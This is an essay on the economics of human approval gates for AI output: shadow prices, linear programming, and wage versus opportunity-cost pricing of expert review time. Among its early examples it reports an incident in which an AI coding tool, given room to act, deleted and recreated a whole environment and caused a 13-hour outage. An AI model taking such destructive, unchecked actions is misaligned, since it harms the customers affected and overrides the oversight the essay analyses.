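# Pricing Scarce Expert Review Time When AI Output Needs Human Approval

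## Approval gates, wages and the value of an expert's time

An approval gate is a rule that an AI output has no effect until a qualified person approves it. The output may be a code change, a payment, a medical letter or a news article. An approval-gated design is an AI system that sends all its outputs, or all those in a named class, through an approval gate. Gates take up the time of experts who are hard to find and usually have other work to do. Economists have a well-developed method for pricing this time, and the price often differs noticeably from the expert's salary.

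In software, for example, a junior engineer might ask an AI coding tool to change the checkout page of an online shop. The tool's change goes into a holding area where it cannot affect customers. A senior engineer reads it, works out what else in the system it might affect, perhaps runs it, and then approves it or sends it back. The change goes live only after approval. This review may take an hour, even if the tool wrote the change in two minutes.

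In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's retail site, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. It said that an engineer in that incident had followed bad advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that AI had written none of the code.

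Whoever is right about the rule, that incident shows that a gate's effect depends heavily on which outputs it covers. A gate on AI-written code would not have applied to the engineer's action. A gate on AI-assisted changes, the wording in the press reports, might well have caught it, but would also have delayed many harmless changes while senior engineers read them.

Designers accept that expense mainly because a gate keeps a person responsible for each action. GeekWire, a technology news site, noted that an earlier dispute about Amazon's cloud division raised the underlying question of who, or what, is responsible when an AI coding tool goes wrong. According to a Financial Times report relayed by the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, in one of the incidents behind that dispute engineers let a coding tool make changes and it deleted and recreated a whole environment, which interrupted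 a customer cost calculator for 13 hours. Amazon publicly contested the newspaper's account. A gate at least attaches a person's name to every change. The approver may also know things the requester does not. The same newsletter suggested that less experienced engineers who trusted AI output too much may have caused the retail outages.

### One hour, two possible prices

Suppose a senior engineer who costs the company $100 an hour spends an hour on a review. Is the cost of the review $100, or the value of the work the engineer would otherwise have done?

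The unit is the expert hour, which is one hour of work by a person qualified to approve the output. Its wage cost, here $100, is what the employer pays for it, including benefits and overheads. Its opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the hour, which may be the expert's own work or the review of another output. If the engineer would otherwise have repaired a fault that was losing the shop $250 in sales, the review had an opportunity cost of $250.

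The remaining terms are easiest to see in a small example. Suppose the engineer has two hours left on a Friday and three one-hour jobs: a review worth $900 to the company, another worth $400, and the $250 repair. The sensible plan is to do both reviews and leave the repair.

- Marginal value is what one particular extra unit adds. The second hour adds $400, although the two hours average $650.
- A binding constraint is a limit that is fully used up, so that relaxing it would raise total value. The two-hour limit binds, because the repair is still waiting when time runs out.
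- The shadow price is the extra value the organisation would gain from one more expert hour, used as well as possible, before paying for that hour. A third hour would go to the repair, so the shadow price is $250.
- The scarcity premium is the shadow price minus the wage cost, here $150.

The phrase "before paying for that hour" is needed because the shadow price measures only what the hour brings in. To decide whether to buy another hour, the company compares $250 with what that hour would cost.

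In this example, the second review's opportunity cost and the shadow price of an hour are both $250, because the repair is the best job left waiting in either case. The two differ when the hours are badly planned. If an engineer skips the $400 review to do the $250 repair, the opportunity cost of that hour is $400, whereas a shadow price is calculated as if the hours were already put to their best uses.

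The wage can also be higher than the review's cost. If the repair were worth only $60, the two-hour limit would still bind, but a third hour would add only $60. The scarcity premium would then be minus $40, and charging the second review at the $100 wage would overstate its cost.

### Why an hour on the payroll can have a price of zero

With five hours instead of two, the engineer finishes all three jobs and has two hours left over. A sixth hour would add nothing, so the shadow price is zero, even though the company pays $500 for the afternoon.

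The company owes the engineer's salary whether the last two hours are spent reviewing code or idle, so one more review in that slack time displaces no other work and adds nothing to the payroll. The price of that time is therefore zero, though people tend to resist this result because the salary is real money. The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the general rule in his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975). His conditions for a best plan include that any good used below the limit of its availability has a price of zero, and that no good has a negative price.

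But the zero holds only over a period in which the number of hours is fixed. Over a year the company could employ fewer engineers and avoid their salaries, which is part of the case for using wages. The slack also has to be real. An engineer with an empty review queue but a half-built payment system to finish has no spare time, because the next review would still delay other work.

Spare expert time helps only if it belongs to someone qualified to do the review. Koopmans attached a separate shadow price to each resource, and experts with different skills are separate resources. A firm may have web engineers with free afternoons and a single cryptographer with a two-month queue. An hour of a web engineer's time might have a shadow price of zero while an hour of the cryptographer's is worth thousands of dollars, even though their salaries could be nearly the same.

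### Where shadow prices come from

The idea began in the late 1930s, when the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust asked mathematicians in Leningrad how to divide five kinds of material among eight peeling machines of differing productivity. In *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, a booklet from 1939, Kantorovich (1960, English translation) estimated that the textbook approach would take about a billion trial calculations and offered a much shorter method.

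A simpler example in the booklet uses no wages or market prices. A workshop makes an item out of two parts, on three types of machine. Making one more of the first part on a milling machine means making two fewer of the second. On a turret lathe it means one and a half fewer, and on an automatic lathe about 2.7 fewer. These are opportunity costs, measured in parts. If every machine makes equal numbers of both parts, the workshop produces 77 complete items a day. If the turret lathes make only the first part, the automatic lathe makes only the second, and the milling machines make whatever is needed to equalize the totals, it produces 86 with the same machines and working day.

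Kantorovich then considered what happens when another input, such as electric current, water or a predetermined number of labour days, runs short. A limit on labour days is close to a fixed supply of expert hours. In his worked example, three excavating machines must do equal amounts of three kinds of earth-moving, and the best plan moves 70.8 cubic metres of each kind per hour. That plan needs 45.4 units of the additional input. If only 43 units are available, the best output falls to 69.6 cubic metres.

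The first of those outputs is slightly wrong, since the booklet's equations give 70.5. With this correction, the cap reduces output by about 0.9 cubic metres an hour, or roughly 0.37 for each missing unit of input. That 0.37 is a shadow price, and the "resolving multipliers" that Kantorovich calculated while solving the problem give the same figure. A footnote adds that where the multiplier on a limit is zero, the plan may use less than the limit allows.

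Kantorovich saw that the multipliers were useful beyond computation. For small changes, they could show what altering the production programme would cost, or whether two groups of machines should swap work. A shadow price for reviewers' time has the same limit. It gives the value of the next hour or few hours, but little indication of the value of doubling the staff.

The booklet stayed unknown in the West for about twenty years. During that time, the American mathematician George Dantzig came to the same kind of problem through planning training, supply and deployment for the US Air Force. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, Dantzig (1981) recalled that the planners of 1946 had no explicit goal to maximise, only ground rules set by those in charge. He wrote down an objective in mid-1947 and that summer proposed the simplex method, a procedure for finding the best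 plan under a set of limits. The theory behind the prices came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who explained it to Dantzig that October in an impromptu 90-minute lecture.

Dantzig complained that people confuse goals with ground rules. For example, a naval officer asked how to win a war will answer that you build battleships. People can make the same mistake with approval gates. "A senior engineer reviews every AI-assisted change" is a ground rule, and it doesn't determine what an hour of the engineer's time is worth. To get a shadow price for that hour, the organisation has to value approved changes and the engineer's own work in the same units, which is usually the hard part.

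Kantorovich renamed his resolving multipliers "objectively determined valuations" in a 1959 book, while Western economists called them shadow prices. He and Koopmans shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics. In the *Award ceremony speech*, Bentzel explained that managers lower down can use shadow prices to judge what is profitable, so an organisation can leave decisions to them without losing efficiency. For example, a team leader who knows that a reviewer's hour is worth $250 this month can decide whether to spend one on a given change without replanning the whole department.

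### Attention as the scarce input

Kantorovich's scarce inputs were machines and materials. Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay on organisations in an information-rich world that human attention is also scarce. In the essay's central passage, which the economics blog Conversable Economist (2015) reproduces, he writes that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits consume lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

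Simon argued that because most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, the cost of a newspaper should include the time spent reading it. For a reader whose time is worth $100 an hour, half an hour of reading adds $50 to the cost. Most of the cost of AI output that needs approval likewise falls on the reviewer when a tool writes a change in two minutes and an engineer takes an hour to check it.

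Organisations easily overlook the limits on their reviewers' time. Simon described a foreign office whose teletype machines fell behind during major world events. It replaced them with much faster line printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could handle the larger volume. Caulfield (2018) quotes the story in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* as an example of an overlooked design principle. A company makes the same mistake when it buys more AI coding capacity for a team whose senior engineers already have full review queues.

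Simon also argued that a new information system lowers the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. A coding tool that turns a one-line request into 600 lines for a senior engineer to read fails that test, though it may be worth having for other reasons. The rabbit example also shows that scarcity depends on the ratio of demand to supply. The same five reviewers can be enough one year and too few the next because the volume of AI output has grown.

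### What the price covers

Pricing should cover all of a reviewer's qualified working time, which includes more than reading. Caulfield describes how the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke alongside Simon, divided attention into a chain of operations: noticing what matters, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. A reviewer who reads a change for ten minutes, spends thirty minutes tracing its effects and then discusses a correction with the author for twenty minutes has used an hour of expert time.

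The price of a reviewer's time should not include the time a change spends waiting for review. A change that waits three days for a twenty-minute review uses only a third of an expert hour. The delay may be expensive, and a full comparison of designs has to count it as a separate cost. The price also doesn't account for reviewers getting tired. It is based on the assumption that an hour of review at five in the afternoon is as good as one at nine in the morning. Where that is false, the remedy is a better estimate of what each review achieves.

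The price contributes to a larger total, the gate's forgone output, which is the value lost because a gate takes expert hours or leaves outputs unapproved, before counting the errors it prevents. On the Friday with two hours and three jobs, suppose the $400 review is needed only because of a gate. Without the gate, that change would go live unread and the engineer would do the $250 repair. The forgone output is then $250, so the gate is worthwhile only if the errors the review catches would have cost at least that much.

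## Calculating the shadow price of a reviewer's hour

The engineer with two hours left on a Friday could see at a glance which job came next. A team that handles hundreds of outputs a week needs a written procedure:

1. List every use of expert hours in a week, including the experts' own work, with its value and the hours it takes.
2. Divide each value by its hours.
3. Rank the uses by value per hour.
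4. Fill the available hours from the top of the ranking.
5. Read the price off the last use served, at the point where the hours run out. If the list runs out first, the price is zero.

The value of a review is what the organisation gains from it before subtracting the reviewer's pay. This value should be an average over everything reviewers check, including the outputs they send back, because those take time too.

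The calculation holds the number of reviewer hours fixed, which makes sense over a period too short for hiring or training. In medicine that period can be long. *Informing Balanced Investment in Services and Health Systems*, a study of tuberculosis care in South Africa, gives the example of health professionals who may take five years to train. Software companies can hire faster, but not within a week.

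### A team of five

Suppose a software company has five experts who together supply 160 hours a week, at a wage cost of $100 an hour. AI tools send them three types of change to approve, for example repairs to the checkout page (type A), new features (type B) and cosmetic changes (type C). Each review takes half an hour. The experts also have up to 80 hours a week of their own work.

| Use | Weekly demand | Value | Hours needed | Value per hour | Hours served |
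|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A reviews | 40 items | $300 each | 20 | $600 | 20 |
| Type B reviews | 80 items | $200 each | 40 | $400 | 40 |
| Own work | 80 hours | $250 an hour | 80 | $250 | 80 |
| Type C reviews | 120 items | $60 each | 60 | $120 | 20 |

The four uses need 200 hours, but the team has 160. Types A and B and the experts' own work take the first 140. The remaining 20 hours are enough to review 40 type C items, which leaves 80 unapproved. One more hour would get two more approved, so the shadow price is $120 and the scarcity premium is $20. The week's work is worth $50,400.

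The ranking has to use value per hour, because value per item can mislead. A $350 change is worth more than any item in the table. But if it takes two hours to review, it brings in only $175 an hour, and the experts should do all their own work first.

Some of the figures hardly affect the price. If type A repairs were worth $3,000 each, the price would still be $120, because the experts would still review all of them and the next hour would still go to type C. The time per review matters much more. If each review took 45 minutes, types A and B would fill 90 hours and leave only 70 for the experts' own work. The next hour would then go to that work, and the price would be $250. So a company that guesses at its review times can get the price wrong by a factor of two, even if it knows exactly what its outputs are worth.

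### The same problem as a linear programme

A linear programme is a search for the largest (or smallest) total when the total and all the limits are simple weighted sums. Let a, b and c be the numbers of items the team reviews, and w the hours it spends on its own work. The team wants to maximise

300a + 200b + 60c + 250w

subject to

0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5c + w ≤ 160

a ≤ 40, b ≤ 80, c ≤ 120, w ≤ 80

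with none of the four below zero.

Each limit has a multiplier, which is the amount the best total rises when that limit goes up by one. McCarl and Spreen (2020) explain in *Duality in Linear Programming* that solving a problem like this also solves a second one, called its dual, whose unknowns are the multipliers. They compare the dual to the problem of a buyer who wants to pay as little as possible for all of the owner's resources. The buyer has to offer prices high enough that the resources used in each product cost at least as much as the product is worth, since otherwise the owner would do better to make the product.

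For this team, the shadow prices in the dual solution are $120 for an expert hour, $240 for a type A item, $140 for a type B item, $130 for an hour of available own work, and $0 for a type C item. The $240 is a type A item's $300 value minus $60 for half an hour of an expert's time. Another type C item would add no value because 80 are already waiting, so neither would a tool that makes more cosmetic changes.

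These multipliers also show why the ranking gives the best plan. Charge every use $120 for each hour it takes. After the charge, a type A item has $240 left over, a type B item $140 and an hour of own work $130, while a type C item just breaks even. The value of any plan, good or bad, is therefore $120 for each hour it uses plus those surpluses. No plan can use more than 160 hours, or include more than 40 type A items, 80 type B items and 80 hours of own work. So no plan can be worth more than

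160 × $120 + 40 × $240 + 80 × $140 + 80 × $130 = $50,400.

The value of the plan from the ranking equals this ceiling. With 161 hours, the ceiling would be $120 higher, and two more type C reviews would reach it. The multiplier on the hours equals the price from the ranking because both measure that $120 increase.

### How far the price holds

The $120 price applies while the team has between 140 and 200 hours. A sixth expert working 32 hours a week would add $3,840 of value for $3,200 in wages. A seventh would have only eight hours of work to do, and would add $960 for another $3,200. If the team instead shrank below 140 hours, it would start to give up its own work and the price would rise to $250. Below 60 hours the price would be $400, and below 20 it would be $600. Because the price depends on how many hours the team has, the cost of the whole gate needs a separate calculation. Removing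 the gate would free far more than an hour or two.

At the edge of a step, an hour has two prices. Suppose one expert takes 20 hours off, which leaves exactly 140. An extra hour would go to type C and add $120, but losing an hour would cost $250 of own work. Ho and Smith (1987), in *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming*, called these the buying and selling shadow prices. They warned that commercial software printed only one set of multipliers without alerting users to the problem. In their example, a company must meet three requirements at the lowest cost. Raising the first requirement adds $18 a unit to the cost, while lowering it saves nothing, so a program might report either $18 or $0.

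The shadow price as defined here is the buying price, so it's $120 in the week with 140 hours. But a new kind of review added that week would take hours from existing work, so the manager should charge $250 for its first hour. The safest check is to plan again with one hour more and one hour fewer, then compare the totals.

### Counting the wage once

The $120 is the total value an extra hour brings in. Many business models instead deduct the ordinary cost of each resource before calculating what a product is worth, so their multiplier covers only the value above that cost.

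Either convention works for the example team. Under the full-value convention, an hour is worth $120, and the company compares that with the full cost of getting another hour. Under the premium convention, the company subtracts the $100 wage from the hourly value of each use, which leaves $500, $300, $150 and $20. The ranking stays the same, and the company compares the multiplier, now $20, with the cost of an extra hour beyond the usual wage. If a contractor charges $115 an hour, the gain is $5 under both conventions, calculated as $120 minus $115 under the first and $20 minus $15 under the second.

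*Linear programming*, an exam article from the accountancy body ACCA, uses the premium convention. A firm makes two products from limited labour and 15,000 kg of materials, which normally cost $8 a kilogram. The best plan earns $135,000 after those costs. With one more kilogram it earns $135,005, so the multiplier is $5. ACCA concludes that the firm should be willing to pay up to $13 for the extra kilogram.

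A shadow price is the most one should pay for another unit beyond the costs the model already includes. Textbooks usually define it as the most one should pay in total. Perry and Crellin (1982), in *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price*, object that this definition is imprecise and can lead to wrong decisions, because the shadow price already accounts for any variable costs included in the products' values. A manager who took the textbook definition literally would turn down materials at $9 a kilogram, even though each kilogram would leave the firm $4 better off.

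Mixing the conventions counts the wage twice, and the mistake can go in either direction:

- Adding the wage to the full value gives $220 an hour. The company would then pay a contractor $200 for an hour that brings in $120. It would also turn away a new type of change worth $90 for a half-hour review, although that is $180 an hour and would only displace type C work.
- Comparing the premium with the whole cost of an hour subtracts the wage twice. A contractor at $110 looks far too expensive next to a multiplier of $20, but would leave the company $10 an hour better off.

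Health economists use the premium convention for staff shortages. *Health care input constraints and cost effectiveness analysis decision rules* (van Baal, Morton and Severens, 2018) gives the example of a health authority that has $2 million for operations but can spend only $1 million of it on staff because doctors are scarce. A traditional operation costs $10,000, including $8,000 for staff. An operation with a surgical robot costs $20,000, but only $5,000 of that is for staff. The best plan is about 91 traditional operations and 55 with the robot. At that point, raising the staff limit by a dollar does 3.3 times as much good as raising the overall budget by a dollar.

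The staff dollar also counts once as ordinary spending, so van Baal and colleagues give it a weight of 1 plus 3.3, or 4.3. With that weight, both kinds of operation cost about $36,700. A newer robot that costs $25,000 per operation, of which only $1,000 is for staff, comes to about $28,300. It has the highest price of the three but the lowest weighted cost. The 4.3 already includes the ordinary cost, so adding that cost again would repeat the $220 mistake.

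The premium convention can go wrong when experts are on fixed salaries. Suppose type C items were worth only $30 each, or $60 an hour. The company owes the salaries either way, so the team should still spend its last 20 hours on type C, and the shadow price is $60. But if the wage is deducted first, type C appears to lose $40 an hour, and the linear programme leaves those 20 hours idle. The multiplier is then zero, and adding the wage back gives a price of $100, which is $40 too high. The company also loses $1,200 of useful work a week. When salaries are fixed, it's better to leave the wage out of the values and subtract it at the end.

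### When hours are not the only limit

Ranking by value per hour works for the example team because its reviews and own work compete only for hours. It can fail when they also compete for something else. McCarl and Spreen give the example of a van builder with room for 12 vans and 280 hours of labour. A "fancy" van takes 25 hours and earns $2,000, or $80 per hour. A "fine" van takes 20 hours and earns $1,700, or $85 per hour. Ranking by value per hour would therefore fill all 12 spaces with fine vans, which earns $20,400 and leaves 40 hours unused. The best plan is eight fancy vans and four fine ones, which earns $22,800.

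The multipliers in this case are $60 for an hour and $500 for a space. Once the builder charges each van $500 for its space, fancy and fine vans both earn $60 an hour and the third version earns about $37. So ranking by value per hour still works if every other scarce resource has a price, but finding those prices requires solving the whole problem.

A second limit can also reduce the price of expert time to zero. Suppose the example company can release only 100 approved changes a week. The best plan is 40 type A items, 60 type B items and all 80 hours of own work, which takes 130 hours. The experts have 30 hours to spare while 20 type B and 120 type C items wait. Another expert hour would add nothing, but raising the release limit by one would add $200. A long approval queue therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are the scarce resource.

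The loss from using a simple ranking anyway may be small. Dakin and Tsiachristas (2024), in *Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints*, tested several methods on a partly invented set of 23 treatments, with a budget of £1.4 billion and 128,000 hours of operating-theatre time. They measured the results in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which weight years of life by health. The best possible plan produced 742,329 QALYs. A ranking by cost-effectiveness that skipped any treatment that no longer fitted within the limits produced 741,228, about 0.15% less. These results are for a health service that could offer a treatment to only some of the eligible patients. When it had to adopt each treatment completely or not at all, the ranking fell about 1% short of the best plan.

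All-or-nothing tasks can cause larger losses in a small team. Suppose the example team's own work is a single 80-hour project that is worthless unless the experts finish it that week, and illness cuts the supply to 130 hours. After the type A and B reviews, only 70 hours are left. If the team follows the ranking strictly, it skips the project, reviews all the type C items and produces $35,200. If it instead drops ten hours of type B reviews, it can finish the project and produce $44,000. The shadow price is then $400, because the next hour would go to type B reviews, whereas with divisible work it would have been $250. Week-long audits might cause this problem, but half-hour reviews don't.

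### Mistakes and how to spot them

Dividing the week's total value by the hours worked overstates the shadow price. The result is $50,400 over 160 hours, or $315 an hour, which is more than two and a half times the shadow price. The average is high because it includes the type A and B reviews, which the team would do anyway. If the company charged $315 an hour for expert time, only those reviews would seem worthwhile, and the experts would sit idle for 100 hours a week while useful work waited. Idle experts and a queue of worthwhile work usually mean the price is too high.

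Using the average does more lasting damage when a company is deciding how much capacity to buy. If the company values an hour at the $315 average, a contractor who charges $200 an hour looks like a bargain, but the company would lose $80 on each hour. *Shadow Prices*, a 1990 article for managers and teachers, warns that people who build their own linear programmes often misread the prices they produce, and that the expensive errors tend to be unwarranted capital investments.

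Another mistake is to set a price above zero when the experts have time to spare. If the team grew to seven experts, it would have 224 hours for 200 hours of work. The last use served would still be type C, so someone in a hurry might write down $120 instead of zero. A company can catch this mistake by checking whether the experts finish the whole list each week, including their own work. If they do, the price should be zero. A higher price would lead the company to turn away work it could do at no extra cost, such as a new type of change worth $30 for a half-hour review.

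Experts who can't replace each other also need separate prices. Suppose only one of the five is qualified to approve type B items, and the other four can do everything else. The specialist has 32 hours a week for 40 hours of type B reviews, so an extra hour of the specialist's time is worth $400. The others have 128 hours and spend the last 28 on type C, after type A and the team's own work, so an extra hour of their time is worth $120. In the linear programme, the single limit of 160 hours becomes two limits, each with its own multiplier.

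If the company kept the single price of $120, it would badly underprice the specialist and might let other teams borrow that person for work worth $150 an hour. A sign of this problem is that valuable items wait while colleagues review trivial ones. Here, 16 type B items worth $200 each go unapproved every week while the other four experts review 56 type C items worth $60 each. The gap between the two prices is also the hourly value of cross-training. If one of the four qualified to approve type B items, the team could move eight hours a week from type C to type B and gain $280 an hour, or $2,240 a week.

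## Choosing between the wage and the value of forgone work

Calculating the example team's shadow price required a table of values and review times, and the result, $120, was only $20 above the wage cost. A manager could have looked up the wage in a minute, and there is a good argument for using it instead where companies can hire easily.

### The case for the wage

In a competitive labour market, a firm hires when an extra hour of work is worth more than it costs and cuts back when it is worth less. It stops adjusting when the last hour is worth about what it costs, so the hourly cost on the payroll already provides an estimate of the value that the linear programme was built to find.

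If AI output doubles, for instance, the example team will have 320 hours of work a week: 40 of type A reviews, 80 of type B, 120 of type C and the same 80 of its own work. With only 160 hours available, it would drop all the cosmetic changes (type C) and half of its own work, and another hour would be worth $250. But a company that can hire any number of experts at $100 an hour would hire five more people, who would add $24,400 of value a week for $16,000 in wages. It would stop at 320 hours because no work would be left, although the last hour, spent on type C reviews, would still bring in $120. In reality cosmetic changes vary in value, so the company would hire until it reached half-hour reviews worth only $50 each. The last hour would then be worth the $100 it costs.

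Being able to hire freely also limits what a gate can cost. Suppose a new rule takes ten hours a week from people who would otherwise review type B items, work worth $400 an hour. The rule costs $1,000 a week, because the company can buy ten more hours at $100 each and review the type B items as before. It would cost $4,000 a week only if the company couldn't replace those hours.

Wages are also hard to manipulate because payroll records them and an auditor can check them. The value of the work an engineer gives up to review, by contrast, is an estimate, usually supplied by people with a stake in the result. An engineer who dislikes reviewing has a reason to overstate it, while the manager who bought the AI tools has a reason to understate it.

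### How governments price staff time

US agencies have to estimate the costs of their major regulations, and staff time often makes up much of the total. *Valuing Time in U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (Baxter, Robinson and Hammitt, 2017) recommended that the health department price paid time at pre-tax wages plus benefits and a share of indirect costs such as office space and supervision. If a manager at a food-processing plant must spend four hours a month on new records, the monthly cost is four hours at the going rate for such managers.

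Baxter and colleagues offer the wage as an estimate of opportunity cost. The manager gives up other work for the same employer, and an employer presumably doesn't pay people more than their work is worth. Strictly, that reasoning makes the wage a minimum estimate of the work's value. They also acknowledge that pay differs from the value of the work where employers face little competition, and they let analysts use another figure when they have better evidence.

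Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives the department's current default, which is simpler still. Analysts without better data double the pre-tax wage. A lawyer on the median wage of $74.58 an hour costs $149.16 an hour. By the same rule, the example team's $100 corresponds to pay of about $50.

Unpaid time gets a much lower price, $20.27 an hour, the median wage after tax. This default would apply to a volunteer who spends an evening checking AI-written bug reports for an open-source project, even if an employer pays several times that rate for the same skills during the day. Baxter and colleagues warn that the method makes a rule look cheaper when its burden falls on unpaid time, and that this conclusion may not be justified.

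The cost study behind the EU's AI Act also used wages. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated what the planned law would add to the cost of a reference AI system worth €170,000. Human oversight came to €7,764:

- €6,400 a year for a tenth of an experienced data scientist's time
- €500 for software
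- €864 for 27 hours of staff time spent on recruitment, software upgrades and training, at €32 an hour, the average for the information and communication sector

Renda and colleagues had to use one figure for kinds of oversight as different as an approval gate and a stop button in a driverless car, and they acknowledged that this made the cost hard to estimate. For an approval gate, the number of hours is a bigger problem than the hourly rate. A tenth of a data scientist's year is about 200 hours, enough for 400 half-hour reviews. The example team's tools produce 240 items a week at the starting volume. Reviewing all of them would take 6,240 hours a year and cost nearly €200,000 at €32 an hour, which is more than the reference system is worth.

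The study also put outside security testers at around €200 an hour, more than six times the staff rate. Some of that difference pays for the testing firm's overheads and profit, but it suggests how far a sector average can be from the price of a specialist hired for a short job. Analysts writing for the UK government noted another limit, that the study calculated only compliance costs, not wider effects such as higher prices for consumers.

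Wage-based appraisal works best for small changes. One regulation that Baxter and colleagues reviewed, for long-term care homes, took 1,384 hours a year per home from staff including doctors, nurses and lawyers. In an organisation of 1,000 people, that is less than 0.1% of working time, and the staff can probably absorb it. In an organisation of ten, it is almost 7%, and other work will suffer.

### Training, licences and shortages that last

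The case for the wage depends on the firm being able to hire, and health services often can't. Dakin and Tsiachristas point out that staff shortages in Britain have persisted for years, with 11% of National Health Service jobs vacant when they wrote, although economic evaluations of treatments usually take a long-run view in which shortages soon clear. They suggest that shortages persist because a dominant employer may hold pay down and because planners struggle to predict how many consultants the service will need by the time it has trained them.

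A health service can't fill such gaps from the general workforce, because patients can't easily judge a doctor's competence and governments therefore regulate who may practise. Van Baal and colleagues describe how this affects treatment for anxiety and depression. A service without enough therapists might do more good by prescribing drugs, even though talking therapy may look like better value when both are costed in money. Training therapists takes time, and they often have to pay for it themselves. An approval gate that requires a licensed professional has the same difficulty.

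Higher pay doesn't always solve the problem either. Van Baal and colleagues note that poor countries struggle to compete with Western salaries. They re-examined a study of eye care in Zambia, where staff were so scarce that only 45% of cataract patients received the expected care. The salary cost of an operation doesn't reflect how many patients went without one.

Dakin and Tsiachristas roughly estimated this kind of gap from how strictly local health bodies had limited referrals for joint replacement before the pandemic. If those limits reflected a shortage of operating-theatre time, each pound spent on theatre time should count as £5.36. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, since the local bodies may have had other reasons to refuse referrals.

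### Experts who are hard to replace

Even without a licence, an expert may know things about a firm that no outsider knows. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, measured how much this matters by studying unexpected deaths. They used German social security records to identify about 34,000 firms with fewer than 30 employees where a worker had died, and compared them with similar firms where nobody had. They excluded workers who had a hospital stay or long illness in the previous five years, so that few employers would have expected the death.

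When a worker died, the firm's remaining workers earned about 0.6% more in the following year and became more likely to stay. Their pay would not have changed if the firm could have hired an equivalent person. Over five years the extra pay came to about €4,241 per firm, or 13% of a year's earnings for the worker who had died. Most of it went to people in the same occupation, and the effect was larger where the local labour market had few such people. After the death of a manager or specialist, colleagues in other occupations earned less. Presumably their work had depended on the person who died, and that person's wage doesn't capture this loss.

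Jäger and colleagues then estimated how much replacing a worker would have to cost to produce these changes in pay. Their estimates ranged from 65% to 278% of the worker's annual salary, depending on the model. The 65% estimate assumes that part of the extra pay reflects longer hours. Estimates from employer surveys are usually closer to one month's pay, partly because they include recruitment and training but not the lost knowledge or the raises that keep colleagues from leaving.

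These estimates come from a model of small German firms where average earnings were around €27,000, so the percentages may not carry over to senior engineers, but they show how friction in hiring could affect the price of an hour. An expert in the example team works 32 hours a week and costs $166,400 a year, about half of which ($83,200) would be salary under the US doubling rule. Replacing that person would cost about $54,000 to $231,000, which adds $8 to $35 an hour when spread over four years of work. If hiring an additional expert costs as much as replacing one, each additional hour costs $108 to $135. The company would still hire people to do type C reviews at $108 but not at $135, and in the second case a shadow price of $120 could last indefinitely beside a wage of $100.

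The same friction can make the wage too high. If AI output fell to half its starting volume, the team would have 140 hours of work for its 160 hours, and the shadow price would be zero. Letting one expert go would save $3,200 a week in wages and lose $1,440 of type C reviews, a net gain of $1,760. But if the company later had to replace that person, volume would need to stay low for between 31 and 131 weeks before the saving covered the cost of replacement. A sensible company might well keep all five experts and, for most of a year or perhaps longer, pay $100 an hour for time with an opportunity cost of zero.

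A headcount freeze has a similar effect in both directions, because managers can neither hire nor dismiss.

### Employers who can hold pay down

An employer has monopsony power when it faces so little competition for staff that it can influence their wages. Such an employer may leave useful work undone even when qualified people would accept the job.

Suppose the example company must offer $110 an hour to attract a sixth expert and then pay the other five the same. The new expert costs $3,520 a week, and the raises cost another $1,600. Each extra hour therefore costs $160, although nobody earns more than $110. A sixth expert who spent the week on type C reviews would bring in $3,840, less than the $5,120 total cost, so the company doesn't hire. The wage stays at $100 and the shadow price at $120.

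For small changes, an employer in this position stops hiring when the last hour is worth

w × (1 + 1/e)

where w is the wage and e is the percentage by which the hours on offer rise when pay rises by 1%. If e is 2, hiring stops while an hour is still worth $150. In a competitive market e is very large, and the formula gives the wage.

The German evidence suggests that such gaps exist. Pay rose for the remaining workers after a colleague died, which implies that they had been worth more to the firm than they earned. Jäger and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Isen, who found that when a worker dies, a firm's revenue falls by more than its labour costs do. Neither study observed the pay of AI reviewers, so neither gives a markdown for them. A gap is more likely at a large hospital system that employs most of the specialists in its region than at a software company in a city full of competitors.

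### The scarce midwife

Health economists debated the choice between pay and forgone work in 2022 and 2023. Their usual rule is to adopt a treatment if its cost per unit of health is below a threshold. In a 2022 editorial, Lindgren raised concerns about how the rule works when money can't buy more of a resource. Siverskog (2023), in *Making the rules make sense*, replied that these concerns largely disappear once the cost is measured properly. For example, when midwives are scarce, the cost of employing one in a new programme is better measured by the health she "would or could have produced" in other care than by her pay.

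Suppose a midwife costs €40 an hour, and the health service is willing to pay €40,000 for a quality-adjusted life-year. A new programme would use 100 hours of her time and produce 0.2 of a life-year, worth €8,000. Her pay for those hours would be €4,000, so the programme appears worthwhile. But if each of her hours on the maternity ward produces 0.003 of a life-year, the ward loses 0.3, and the programme leaves patients worse off overall. The ordinary rule gives the right answer if her time is priced at €120 an hour, the value of what the ward loses. Van Baal and colleagues' surgical-robot example puts extra weight on staff spending for the same purpose.

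The words "would or could" cover the case of a badly run ward, where the midwife might be filling in forms and taking her away loses very little. Siverskog avoided this problem by starting from the best possible allocation, as a shadow price calculation does.

Siverskog's argument applies only while the shortage lasts. If the service could hire another midwife for €40 an hour, the ward would lose nothing and her pay would be the right cost.

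### A $315 scan and $128,000 of reading

Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer program curl, gave a talk in October 2026 about the high volume of AI-generated security reports. A slide in Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes figures for an AI scan of a large application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in security engineers' time.

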